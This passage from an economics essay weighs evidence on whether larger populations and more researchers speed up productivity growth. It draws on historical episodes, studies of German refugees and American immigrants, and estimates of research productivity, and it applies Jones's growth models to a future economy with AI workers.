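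Larger groups improved the complex tool more. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make it and fall back on the simple one, as Henrich's model predicts. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Both conclusions could be true on different measures, since a group of 16 can have a better top player than a pair and still achieve less per member. Output per member also matters for economic growth, because it shows how much of the extra effort goes into duplicated work.

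Other experiments also gave conflicting results. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles, alone or in groups of three, and pass on what they had learned. The groups made more progress. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2019 experiment with paper planes, designs flew further over time when each learner saw one earlier participant's work. They improved about as much when people worked alone by trial and error. Learners who saw two or four designs had better planes to copy but didn't improve on them, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

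These experiments are good evidence that small groups can lose difficult skills, but the groups are tiny and the tasks have known solutions, so we can learn little from them about whether a million researchers would make discoveries faster than half a million. Modern societies also write things down, and firms can copy AI software exactly, so the copying errors that cause skill loss in Henrich's model would hardly affect AI workers.

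### Refugees and immigrants

Larger cities produce more patents, but inventive people also move to large cities, so forced migration gives a better test. After the Second World War, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from eastern Europe settled in West Germany and raised its population by almost 20%. Bombing had destroyed much of the housing in the cities, so officials sent many of the expellees to rural counties.

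Michael Peters (2022), in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, found that West German counties that received more refugees still had larger populations decades later, along with more manufacturing jobs and higher income per person. He then fitted a growth model in which a larger local workforce encourages firms to create new products. Using this model, he estimated that the refugees raised West German income per person by about 12% after 25 years.

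This is a large effect. In Jones's model, with r at 0.32 and capital's exponent at 0.3, 20% more people would eventually raise income per person by about 9%, but only if West Germany depended entirely on its own ideas. If it could use the whole world's ideas, the 8 million newcomers, who were only 0.3% of the world's population, would have raised TFP by about 0.1%. The German gains therefore probably came more from new factories, products suited to local markets and wider use of existing technology than from discoveries at the world frontier.

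The main weakness is that the 12% figure depends on the model. The county comparison shows that counties with more refugees did better than other counties, but some of their gains may have been the other counties' losses. West Germany was also rebuilding and catching up with American technology, so extra workers may have been unusually useful.

*Immigration, Innovation, and Growth* (Konrad Burchardi and colleagues, 2020) studies US counties using 130 years of migration records. Immigrants tend to choose places that are already doing well, so simply comparing counties would exaggerate their effect. The researchers instead used accidents of timing. If many Poles happened to reach the United States while a county was attracting migrants from everywhere, that county gained a Polish community. Later Polish immigrants were more likely to settle there, whatever the state of its economy.

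Counties that received more immigrants for such reasons produced more patents. The effect was stronger for educated immigrants. It spread to neighbouring counties but faded quickly with distance. Burchardi and colleagues estimated that the increase in immigration since 1965 may have raised American innovation and wages by about 5%. That figure also relies on a model, and patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Still, this is better evidence of an effect on invention than the German study, because it measures inventions directly.

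### More people from falling mortality

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, found a much less encouraging result. From the 1940s, new drugs, vaccines and insecticides sharply reduced deaths from infectious disease around the world, and countries where these diseases had killed the most people stood to gain the most. Acemoglu and Johnson used each country's earlier death rates and the dates of the medical advances to predict how much its life expectancy would rise for reasons unrelated to its own economy.

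A 1% rise in life expectancy increased population by 1.7% to 2%. A country where life expectancy rose from 40 to 60 years would therefore end up with roughly twice as many people. Total output rose much less than we would expect if healthier people were simply more productive, and Acemoglu and Johnson found no evidence that income per person increased.

David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink objected in 2014 that the countries with the largest health gains had started with the worst health. If poor health in 1940 slowed later growth, it could hide the benefits of better health. Acemoglu and Johnson replied with further tests that again showed no positive effect. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns the effect of health at least as much as the effect of a larger population.

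The study is a weak test of whether people produce ideas, as is any comparison between countries that share ideas. But it is a good measure of how a country copes when its population grows faster than its land and equipment.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how long the effects take to appear. In the Solow–Swan example, doubling the workforce immediately cuts output per worker by 19%. In Jones's model, doubling research effort raises TFP by only 8% after ten years and 21% after 50. A study that covers a decade or two can therefore find a loss even if the larger population eventually makes people richer.

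Fixed land can make the loss permanent. If land's exponent is a third, doubling the population reduces income per person by 21% unless technology improves. With r at 0.32, the extra researchers eventually raise TFP by 25%, which almost cancels the loss. If land's exponent is 0.1, the same doubling eventually leaves income per person about 17% higher. The same value of r can therefore produce no gain in a farming country and a clear gain in an industrial one, which fits the contrast between Acemoglu and Johnson's result and Peters's.

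The extra people also differed. When mortality falls, many of them are at first children, who need years of food and schooling before they work, whereas the German refugees included many adults who already spoke the language and had a trade. Burchardi and colleagues' stronger result for educated immigrants also suggests that headcount misses much of what matters. This supports Cowen's emphasis on the quality of people, although it doesn't show that numbers are unimportant.

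Larger markets encourage innovation only if the new people have money to spend. A firm can then spread the cost of designing a product over more customers. West Germany's refugees soon earned wages and bought manufactured goods, but families close to subsistence spend most of their income on food, which gives manufacturers much less reason to develop anything new.

Like the refugees, AI workers would start work already skilled and would need little farmland. But they wouldn't buy anything themselves, so the market for new products would grow only as fast as spending by their owners and anyone else who received income from their work.

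## Historical episodes of population growth without productivity gains

The refugees and immigrants in these studies joined economies that already worked well. Far more of the world's population growth has happened in places where incomes hardly rose, and those places are the best evidence for Cowen's view that the models leave too much out.

In 1700, China had 138 million people and Great Britain had 6.2 million, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. China's population then tripled in 140 years while the average person became much poorer. Sub-Saharan Africa has about five times as many people as in 1960, and most of them are still poor. Some small places have excelled. Renaissance Florence had only about 60,000 people, as Cowen pointed out to Patel when he argued that "the numbers model doesn't predict very well."

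Florence is the weakest of these examples. Several European cities were as large, so picking the most brilliant one in hindsight guarantees an example of great achievement by a small population. Its art also didn't come with economic growth. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) shows that Italian income per person rose and fell between 1300 and 1800 without any lasting gain. But Florence does illustrate that population size alone can't explain creative output, since equal numbers of people can produce vastly different amounts of it.

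### Denser but not richer

Flat incomes in farming societies are a poor test of population-based growth models, because better technology in a Malthusian economy leads to more people instead of higher incomes.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested whether better technology before 1500 led to larger populations rather than higher incomes. They used the number of years since most people in a country had taken up farming as a proxy for its technology. Among 31 countries in 1500, 1% more time since the start of farming was associated with 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per person, which wasn't statistically significant. A country that had farmed for twice as long was therefore about 2.5 times as densely populated and perhaps 12% richer per person.

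Early farming societies might have had other advantages that made them densely populated. To account for this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication in each region, which affected when farming began but probably had little direct effect on population thousands of years later. In a larger sample of 96 countries, this method gave an even bigger effect on density: 2.08%.

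The income figures are the weak point because they come from Angus Maddison, who set some of his early estimates at or near bare subsistence, which would hide real differences between countries. When Ashraf and Galor reweighted the countries to allow for poor data, 1% more time since the start of farming still never raised income by more than 0.3%.

Low incomes before 1500 are therefore no evidence against population-based models. They aren't much evidence for the models either, because Ashraf and Galor tested whether technology increases population, and the models also require population to increase technology.

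### China from 1700 to 1840

Qing China is a harder case because historians have estimated its TFP as well as its income. *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021) estimates that total output rose by 74% between 1700 and 1840 while the population tripled. Income per person therefore fell by 42%, from about $1,030 to $600 in 1990 dollars.

Measuring from 1700 exaggerates the decline. A civil war in the seventeenth century had killed about a quarter of the population and left the survivors with more land, so incomes were unusually high by then. Measured from 1620, incomes fell 26%.

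A shortage of land accounts for part of the fall in income per person. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that between the 1690s and the 1840s, China's population grew by 0.70% a year and its farmland by only 0.27%, while income per person fell by 0.30% a year. They attribute 0.09 percentage points of that fall to less land per person, 0.11 to less equipment and education per person, and the remaining 0.10 to falling TFP. Over the 150 years, TFP fell by 14%. It also fell in the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region.

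Population-based models predict that TFP should have risen, but by less than we might expect. With r at 0.32, nearly tripling the population should eventually raise TFP by 40%, but the adjustment is extremely slow when technology is barely improving at the start. If Chinese technology was improving by 0.05% a year in 1690, Jones's research equation gives a gain of only 12% by 1840.

The measured 14% fall in TFP is also uncertain. Nobody has good data on Chinese equipment, so Broadberry and Zhai assume that it grew in line with output, and they use the number of book titles as a measure of education. They give land a weight of 20%, which may be too low. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in an earlier paper also called *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, report that tenants usually paid about half their crop in rent. Farming made up two thirds of output, so land's share was probably nearer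 a third. With that weight, and correspondingly less for labour, TFP fell by only about 7%. The population figures alone have a margin of error of at least 6%, so TFP may not have fallen at all, though a gain of 12% still looks unlikely.

The farming data support the same conclusion. By 1840 there were nearly twice as many people for each unit of farmland, and the share of men working in farming had hardly changed. If labour's exponent in farming was a half, the extra workers alone should have raised grain yields by about 38%, but yields rose by only 23%.

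Peter Solar disputes the income estimates. In *China's GDP*, he showed that the original series exaggerated government spending, mostly under the earlier Ming dynasty, and questioned whether the peak around 1700 was real. Broadberry and colleagues corrected the spending figures but kept the peak, and replied that historians disagree very little about Qing population. In a later paper, *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Solar complains that they dismissed most of his concerns, particularly about population. If he is right about the peak, income and TFP both fell less than the estimates show. But wages also point to a decline in income. In Suzhou and Shanghai, a labourer's wages fell from 1.7 times the cost of a family's basic needs in 1738 to 0.8 times in 1818.

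TFP can fall even while people keep their knowledge and continue inventing, if the economy uses its resources less well. This may have happened in China, where grain markets became less connected during this period. China's experience therefore shows that a growing population doesn't guarantee rising productivity, but it is weaker evidence about how many new ideas people had.

### The comparison with Britain

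Britain's population grew about as fast as China's over the same period, with the opposite result. The table gives annual growth rates from Broadberry and Zhai, along with some other periods.

| Place and period | Population | Income per person | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 980s–1120s | 0.87% | −0.09% | 0.13% |
| China, 1690s–1840s | 0.70% | −0.30% | −0.10% |
| Britain, 1640s–1690s | −0.05% | 0.88% | 0.49% |
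| Britain, 1690s–1830s | 0.74% | 0.34% | 0.31% |
| Holland, 1540s–1620s | 1.05% | 0.87% | 0.78% |
| Holland, 1720s–1800s | 0.68% | −0.64% | −0.29% |

Broadberry and Zhai report fifteen such periods for the three economies. Across all fifteen, the correlation between population growth and TFP growth is 0.01.

This is evidence against the view that a country's own population growth determines its productivity growth. The models don't imply that view, because countries can use each other's ideas. Comparing China's 138 million people with Britain's 6.2 million is therefore misleading, because British inventors drew on the science and crafts of a continent with about 120 million people.

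Even with this defence, a model with population as its only input can't explain why China and Europe diverged. If China had access to Europe's ideas, it should have shared in the gains. If it didn't, it should have produced about as many ideas as Europe in 1700, and more by 1840, when China's population was much larger.

### Sub-Saharan Africa since 1960

Sub-Saharan Africa had about 230 million people in 1960 and has more than 1.2 billion now. Income per person has risen by an average of less than 1% a year since 1960, and it fell between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins estimated in 2003 that total factor productivity in 19 of the region's countries was roughly the same in 2000 as in 1960.

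Rapid population growth by itself explains little of the gap between African and rich-country incomes. In the Solow–Swan model, an economy whose workforce grows by 2.7% a year ends up with income per person only about 8% lower than one whose workforce grows by 1%, because it has to spread its investment over more new workers. Scarce land makes the loss larger, and Acemoglu and Johnson's study of falling mortality suggests that the early losses can be considerable. But the income gap is many times larger than that.

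In Jones's model, invention depends on the number of researchers. The region employs only about 1% of the world's researchers, so a fivefold increase in its population added very little to the world's research effort. The model therefore predicts no noticeable effect on the world's technology.

The model can't explain why the region hasn't adopted more existing technology. Cowen gives the example of clean water, which people in other poor regions have successfully supplied using the same methods. Growth models that treat technology as freely available leave out the utilities, tax offices and courts that a water system depends on. This is a fair criticism of using such models to predict living standards in a particular country, but it isn't evidence that extra researchers produce no ideas.

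### Doubling the world's workforce around 1990

In one sense, the doubling of the world's labour force that Patel asked Cowen about has already happened. The economist Richard Freeman calculated that when China, India and the former Soviet bloc opened to world markets, they doubled the number of workers in the global economy, from 1.46 billion to 2.93 billion by 2000. World output kept growing at around 3% a year.

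The doubling was mostly a change in who traded with whom, so this episode supports Cowen less strongly than it first appears to. These workers were already alive, and statisticians already counted what they produced in world output. The number of extra researchers who began to share ideas with the rest of the world is more relevant. Suppose the opening eventually increased the world's research effort by half. With r at 0.32, TFP would end up 14% higher. Even if the whole gain arrived within 50 years, it would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, which would be very hard to see in the data. The episode is easily consistent with the model, so it is weak evidence for or against it.

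The countries that opened up fared very differently. China's income per person has risen more than tenfold since 1990, while its population has grown by about a quarter. India's income per person has roughly quadrupled, while its population has grown by more than half. Russia's output fell by around 40% in the 1990s, although its population and their schooling were nearly the same as before. Institutions mattered far more than population size in the short run.

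A smaller but clearer test came after 1992, when many Soviet mathematicians moved to American universities, bringing results that few people in the West knew. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that American mathematicians in the same fields then published less, and that the newcomers' work roughly made up for the loss, with no sign of a large increase in the total. The number of university posts had hardly grown, so the newcomers mainly added competition for the same jobs. This is some of the best evidence for Cowen's bottlenecks, although papers published over a decade or two are an imperfect measure of ideas.

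### China after 1978

China's rapid growth began in 1978, when it already had more than 950 million people. Its population growth was slowing at the time, but its policies were changing. The government let farmers sell what they grew, allowed private firms and admitted foreign investors. Patel's counterexample supports Cowen just as well, because it shows that even a billion people can achieve little under bad policies.

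Bosworth and Collins later estimated that Chinese output per worker grew by 7.3% a year between 1978 and 2004. They attributed 3.6 percentage points of this to TFP growth and most of the rest to additional equipment. Cowen's reply that China started from a low income explains the TFP growth well, since firms could copy foreign methods and workers could leave unproductive farms for factories.

His reply is weaker on equipment. The gains from adding equipment usually fade as a country gets richer, but they don't have to if investors can also add AI workers.

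Cowen also told Patel that China is the least successful Chinese society, partly because of its scale. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore are much richer, but they adopted market policies decades earlier. China was just as large before 1978 as after it, so size can't explain why its growth sped up. Institutions, which Cowen himself emphasizes, explain the income gap between these societies better than scale does.

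### Paying people to invent

Long before Cowen's criticism, Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) had already included a factor besides population. It starts with the same loop between population and ideas as Kremer's model, then adds the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes or rich patrons. Jones treats this share as a measure of how well institutions, especially property rights, reward invention.

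The share determines how many people try to invent. Workers move to whichever job pays better until wages are equal, so if inventors as a group receive 5% of output, they also make up 5% of the workforce. The research equation becomes

new ideas per year = d × (π × L)^λ × A^φ

where L is the workforce and π is the inventors' share. A country with many people but a π near zero produces few ideas.

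In Jones's simulation, people produced about 110,000 times as many ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. He divides this increase into three factors that multiply: 108 from a larger population, 4 from old discoveries making new ones easier, and 245 from better rewards for inventors. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for 40% of the increase and rewards for 48%. Without the twentieth century's improvement in rewards, the Industrial Revolution in his model would have come more than 300 years later.

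Jones himself gave more weight to the rewards for inventors than to population in his account of history. He first called these rewards the single most important factor, then softened this to "arguably the single most important factor" in the published version of *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001).

The factor of 245 is uncertain. Jones added changes in π to make the simulation match the population record exactly, so π includes the effect of anything else that made people more inventive, such as printing, schools or the scientific method. The result also depends on his assumption that old discoveries make new ones easier. The later American estimate of φ implies that old discoveries make new ones harder, in which case changes in π would have to account for even more.

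### Education and institutions

Oded Galor and David Weil added education in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000). At first, a larger population slowly speeds up invention, as in Kremer's model. Faster technological change makes schooling more valuable, because educated people cope better with new methods. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating each one more. Educated people also invent more, so technology improves faster still and schooling becomes even more valuable. Eventually, population growth falls and income per person starts to rise quickly.

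Population matters a great deal in this model, but mainly because it starts the second loop. Once that loop is running, technology can keep improving even if population stops growing, which fits the last two centuries in rich countries much better than a model based only on headcount. The model doesn't explain why Britain took off before China. China's larger population should have started the loop first, unless something else made Chinese parents less willing or able to pay for schooling.

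Justin Yifu Lin gave an institutional explanation in 1995, which Broadberry and Zhai summarise. Before modern science, most inventions came from the everyday experience of farmers and craftsmen, so countries with more of them, such as China, made more lucky discoveries. Later inventions came increasingly from deliberate experiments, and Lin argues that China's imperial bureaucracy and ideological unity blocked the growth of experimental science. If he is right, population drove invention for a long time, until invention came to depend more on experiments.

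The first half of Lin's argument fits the evidence fairly well. TFP grew by 0.13% a year under the Northern Song dynasty around the eleventh century, when Chinese ironmakers were already using coke and Chinese shipbuilders led the world. The second half is harder to test. The Song dynasty also had a powerful bureaucracy, chosen by examination, so bureaucracy alone can't have stopped progress. Broadberry and colleagues conclude in their 2017 paper that Europe's lead had "deep institutional roots". Their main evidence is that the lead began before the Industrial Revolution. An early start counts against explanations based on coal and colonies, but it would fit several other slow-moving causes equally well.

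### Do the extra factors save the model?

Cowen's main point is that population alone doesn't predict which countries become productive or when. Jones, Galor and Weil in effect concede this, because they all had to add other factors to match the historical record. The "one-factor model" criticism is fair of Kremer's 1993 model but not of Jones's later work.

These episodes don't show that population is unimportant. In Jones's equation, population and institutions multiply each other, so doubling the number of people has the same proportional effect on new ideas whether institutions are good or bad. Tripling a tiny flow of ideas still leaves a tiny flow, which roughly matches China's record. But believers in the model can then blame institutions for every failure and credit population with every success. Avoiding this requires measuring institutions separately or comparing places with similar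 institutions, and the studies of German refugees and American immigrants come closest to doing so.

The other factors can also contribute only a limited amount in future. If 3% of workers now do research, that share can rise at most 33-fold, and years of schooling can't rise forever either. The number of researchers has no such ceiling if machines can be researchers. So even if institutions explain more of past growth than population does, the number of AI workers may still determine most of future growth.

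### AI workers in existing institutions

If institutions multiply the effect of researchers, bad institutions delay faster growth but don't prevent it. In the model with AI workers, the effect of institutions is part of the constant d, which doesn't appear in the condition r + β > 1. If poor institutions make research a tenth as productive, and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, ten times as many researchers would make up for it. A human population growing by 1% a year takes 231 years to grow tenfold, but an AI workforce growing by 30% a year takes about nine. Institutions that kept a country poor for centuries might therefore hold back AI workers for only about a decade.

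If institutions instead set a ceiling, extra AI workers achieve very little once they reach it. Cowen's example of slow drug approval assumes this kind of limit. He invited Patel to sit down with a university committee planning how to use AI in the curriculum, and predicted it would produce only a report. He also expects more people to oppose AI as it changes the world they know, and says he can't predict how that fight will end.

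Patel replied that AI workers would be conscientious as well as clever, and would write the best reports the US Food and Drug Administration had ever seen. That would help if the delay comes from slow paperwork, but not if it comes from clinical trials that need years to show whether a drug is safe, or from officials who have no reason to hurry.

Both descriptions are probably right for different parts of the economy. The Soviet mathematicians met something close to a ceiling because universities didn't create many new posts for them. A chip company can decide how many AI engineers to use, and it profits if they succeed. AI workers would also avoid some of the historical handicaps, since they would have access to nearly all published knowledge. Their owners would presumably use them first in firms that can already use them well, so Qing China is a poor guide to the first few years. It is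 a better guide to what might happen later in hospitals, schools and government offices, where nobody gains much by changing how things are done.

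## Research effort and productivity since 1930

Poor institutions may explain why Qing China's large population produced so few new methods. That explanation applies much less to the United States since 1930, where firms and governments funded more and more research and could use the results. The American record is therefore a better test of how much additional researchers contribute.

### The 1995 test

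In Romer's first model, TFP growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that this prediction conflicts with data from rich countries. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose more than fivefold after the early 1950s. If TFP had been growing by 1% a year before that increase, Romer's equation implies that it would have grown by more than 5% a year afterward, but growth didn't rise at all.

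A companion article, *Time Series Tests of Growth Models* (Jones 1995), rejected models in which a higher investment rate permanently raises growth. It found that extra investment affected growth for only eight to ten years. American adults' average schooling rose from 9.3 years in 1950 to 12.6 years in 1986, and growth didn't speed up then either.

Romer's model could be right only if something else had slowed growth for decades by just enough to offset the effect of the additional researchers, and few economists believed that. Even Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt, who reject Jones's own theory, agree that the data refuted the early models.

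### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, extended the test back to the 1930s and applied it to individual products. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is TFP growth divided by research effort. If 100 researchers once raised TFP by 2% a year and it now takes 200 to achieve the same growth, research productivity has halved.

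By this measure, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Each 1% rise in TFP went with a 3.1% fall in research productivity, and dividing 1 by 3.1 gives the r of 0.32 used in earlier sections.

Computer chips are the best single case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, or 35% a year, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by only 0.2% for each 1% rise in transistor density, so r for chips is about 5. At the other extreme, research productivity for corn and soybeans fell by 6% or 7% for each 1% rise in yields, so r is about 0.15.

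Bloom and his colleagues compared the amount of medical research with the years of life saved. For each published clinical trial on cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one by 2006. The earlier rise shows that research productivity doesn't decline in every field and decade.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asked why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. In absolute terms, chip researchers have become far more productive, since eighteen times as many of them now add millions of times as many transistors to a chip with each doubling. Switching to absolute terms changes little for the whole economy, because TFP has only roughly tripled since the 1930s and a researcher's absolute contribution has still fallen about 13-fold.

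### How uncertain r is

The figure of 0.32 looks more precise than it is. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) used the number of researchers in five rich countries and got estimates from 0.05 to 0.33. Jones measures TFP so that a 1% rise eventually raises output per worker by 1%, whereas in the production function given earlier, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises it by about 1.5%. Converted to the units used here, his range is 0.03 to 0.22, entirely below 0.32.

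| Estimate | r | Effect of a lasting tenfold rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, Jones's lowest | 0.03 | TFP 8% higher |
| Corn and soybeans | about 0.15 | yields about 40% higher |
| US economy, Jones's highest | 0.22 | TFP 67% higher |
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | TFP 110% higher |
| Computer chips | 5 | density 100,000 times higher |

Errors in the data could bias r in either direction. Research has moved from workshops into formal laboratories, where statisticians can count it, so true effort has probably grown more slowly than measured effort. If the share of workers in research grew half as fast as the figures show, Jones's best-fitting value, converted to r, would rise from 0.18 to 0.29. Output may also have grown faster than the statistics show, because they account poorly for new products. If output per hour grew 3% a year instead of the measured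 2%, his r would rise to 0.32. But researchers in China and elsewhere now contribute ideas that Americans use, and counting them would make research effort grow faster and r smaller.

The calculation also attributes nearly all TFP growth to research. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, says that other values are "certainly possible", because r and the growth of true research effort must both be estimated from a single number, the growth that ideas contributed.

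Values of r from 0.1 to 0.5 seem defensible for the economy as a whole. The estimate of 0.03 is right only if researchers duplicate each other's work on a huge scale and the productivity slowdown of the 1970s was entirely real. But it can't be ruled out, and since acceleration requires r + β > 1, an r of 0.03 would mean that even a 5% share of income for land would stop an economy of AI workers from accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu use only the 0.32 estimate, which makes their case for hyperbolic growth look stronger than the range of estimates justifies.

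### Cowen's remark about world population

Cowen told Patel that many fields had become less innovative even though the world's effective population had grown. Evidence from Bloom and his colleagues supports this claim if "less innovative" means fewer advances per researcher, but it doesn't show that the extra researchers achieved nothing.

If TFP was growing by 2% a year in the 1930s and research effort had then stayed the same for 70 years, TFP growth would have fallen below 0.4% a year with r at 0.32. On this account, the 23-fold rise in effort kept growth going. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly suggests that American growth might have slowed without electricity, computers and the internet, even though they never pushed it above 2%.

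Purchasing power is also a poor measure of research effort. In the five countries Jones studied, the workforce grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 1993, while the number of researchers grew by 4.8%. Most of the world's population growth happened elsewhere, in countries that employed few researchers.

Cowen could fairly reply that nobody has observed what would have happened if research effort had stayed flat. A theory that explains steady growth by two large forces that happen to cancel needs to be falsifiable, and semi-endogenous theory is. It predicts that if research effort grows more slowly for long enough, TFP growth will slow too. Several decades of steady TFP growth with flat research effort would refute it.

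### Where American growth came from

In his 2002 article, Jones used his model to break down the growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 1993, which was 2% a year. More schooling accounted for 0.63 percentage points, as adults gained about four years of education and each year raised output by 7%. New ideas accounted for about 1.4 points. Most of this came from a rise in the share of workers doing research, and growth of the workforce contributed only 0.06 to 0.40 points, depending on r.

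His later accounting covers output per person since 1950 and adds two sources.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Talent was better used mainly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, which let more people into jobs they were good at. Jones calls his calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and it rests partly on assumptions. He sets his version of r at one third, assumes that the workforce grows by 1% a year, and attributes the rest to the rising share of workers in research. This implies that the share grows by 2% a year, although he had earlier measured 3.6%. With the measured figure, population would account for about 0.2 points instead of 0.3, a minor source either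 way.

Jones's model is therefore "one-factor" only in the very long run, once schooling and the share of workers in research have stopped rising. The label is wrong over decades, and also over the past few centuries, for which his simulation gave more weight to better rewards for inventors than to population.

The share of workers doing research could keep rising for a long time. If the share is 3% under a broad definition of research and grows by 2% a year, it reaches 30% after about 115 years. Schooling is closer to its limit. In the United States, the shares of young people finishing high school and college have hardly changed since the 1990s.

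Cowen thinks that the quality of the best people matters more than how many people there are. Jones concludes that improving researchers can't indefinitely substitute for adding more of them. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years make her about 2.7 times as productive, but the next generation has to be educated from the beginning. This argument is convincing for people but doesn't apply to AI workers, because a firm that improves its software keeps the improvement.

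### The rival theory

Economists who disliked the conclusion that growth depends on population explained the 1995 result another way. Models such as Peretto's build on Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998), in which a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products. Growth then depends on the share of resources a society devotes to research, regardless of its population.

This theory and Jones's both fit rising researcher numbers and steady growth, but their predictions differ when the number of researchers grows more slowly. Ha and Howitt (2006) found in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* that this slowdown had already happened. The growth rate of the research workforce in the five rich countries fell by more than two thirds between the early 1950s and 2000. American TFP growth dipped and recovered but showed no overall trend. American research spending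 stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, and the rival to Jones's theory predicts steady growth when that share is stable.

Ha and Howitt also fitted both theories to the data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used each to predict productivity up to 2000. Jones's theory did worse in eleven of twelve comparisons, and its average error was nearly twice as large. It repeatedly predicted a slowdown that didn't happen. In a third test, they checked which pairs of series don't drift apart in the long run, even if each one wanders. Jones's theory implies that this holds for TFP and research effort, while the rival theory implies that it holds for research spending and GDP. They found only the second relationship.

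This is the most serious evidence against semi-endogenous theory, but it has two weaknesses. Military and space research grew in the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off, which explains much of the fall in the growth rate of the number of researchers. When Ha and Howitt left that research out, the number of civilian researchers grew at a nearly constant rate, as Jones's theory requires, and civilian research spending rose steadily as a share of GDP, which the rival theory can't easily explain. Forecasts from the rival theory were still more accurate. Ha and Howitt preferred to include military research because it helped to create the modern computer industry. That is a good reason, but economists can reasonably disagree about whether to include it, and the trends depend on that choice.

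The other weakness is that the data stop in 2000, when a computer boom was lifting American productivity. Growth slowed a few years later, as Jones's theory had predicted. By 2019, research spending had risen to about 3.1% of GDP, higher than in any year of Ha and Howitt's sample, so the rival theory would have predicted faster growth.

Later studies divide roughly along this line. Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, found support for the rival theory in American data from 1960 to 2007. Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, found evidence against that theory in data up to 2018, along with consistent signs that useful ideas are getting harder to find. The 2017 version of that paper forecast that growth in American output per worker would eventually settle between zero and 1.1% a year.

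Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, attributes some of the disagreement to poor methods. Many earlier studies filled gaps in the research data by interpolation, or used tests that were too likely to show that research's share of the economy is stable. Interpolation is a problem for Ha and Howitt, who relied on Jones's estimates of the number of foreign researchers before 1965. Herzer's results favour semi-endogenous theory.

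*R&D Policy and Schumpeterian Growth* provides contrary evidence. In American manufacturing, tax credits for research had a long-lasting effect on growth, while the effect of subsidies soon faded. But a long-lasting effect is weak evidence for a permanent one. In Jones's model, assuming researchers don't duplicate each other's work, a boost that doubles TFP growth from 1% to 2% takes 14 years to fade by half if r is about a third, 41 years if r is 1, and about 200 years if r is 5. In a field like chips, nobody could distinguish a fading effect from a permanent one within a lifetime.

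Single products provide a better test. If new products dilute research, research on one old product should be as effective as ever. Bloom and his colleagues found that it had become less effective for chips and crops, and they found the same decline in data on individual firms. They may have exaggerated the decline by studying products that have been around for decades, since the easiest improvements to a product come early. Even so, an 18-fold rise in effort on one product, with no faster progress, is very hard to reconcile with the dilution theory. Together with the slowdown since the mid-2000s, this makes semi-endogenous theory the more likely of the two, though 70 years of data from one economy aren't conclusive.

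### If AI multiplies research effort

In Jones's model, a one-time tenfold rise in research effort raises the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate. However, AI research effort might keep growing. If it grows by 30% a year, TFP eventually grows by 9.7% a year with r at 0.32, 6.7% with r at 0.22, and 1% with r at 0.03.

With AI workers, the rival theory could count against the sceptics, even though it says that population doesn't drive growth. Ha and Howitt's simplest version ties the number of products to the number of people, who start new firms and product lines. If AI research rose tenfold while the human population stayed the same, each product would get ten times as much research. TFP growth would rise as much as tenfold and stay at the higher rate, as in Romer's model. It would keep rising for as long as firms added AI researchers.

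If AI workers also launch new products, and the number of products rises tenfold too, TFP growth doesn't change. This seems plausible for software and less so for cars or medicines, where a new product needs factories or trials and enough customers to pay for them. Ha and Howitt also consider a version in which the number of products follows the size of the market. In that version, TFP growth depends only on the share of GDP spent on research, which can't rise much more than 30-fold from today's level. Total output could still accelerate, as it does in the Solow–Swan model with AI labour when TFP rises steadily.

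These figures all assume that each AI researcher has the usual research equipment. Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for laboratories and materials as well as salaries. If equipment has an exponent of 0.4 in research, as Davidson assumes, ten times as many researchers sharing the same laboratories provide only four times the effort. With r at 0.32, TFP would end up 56% higher instead of 110% higher.

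## Simulations of an economy with AI workers

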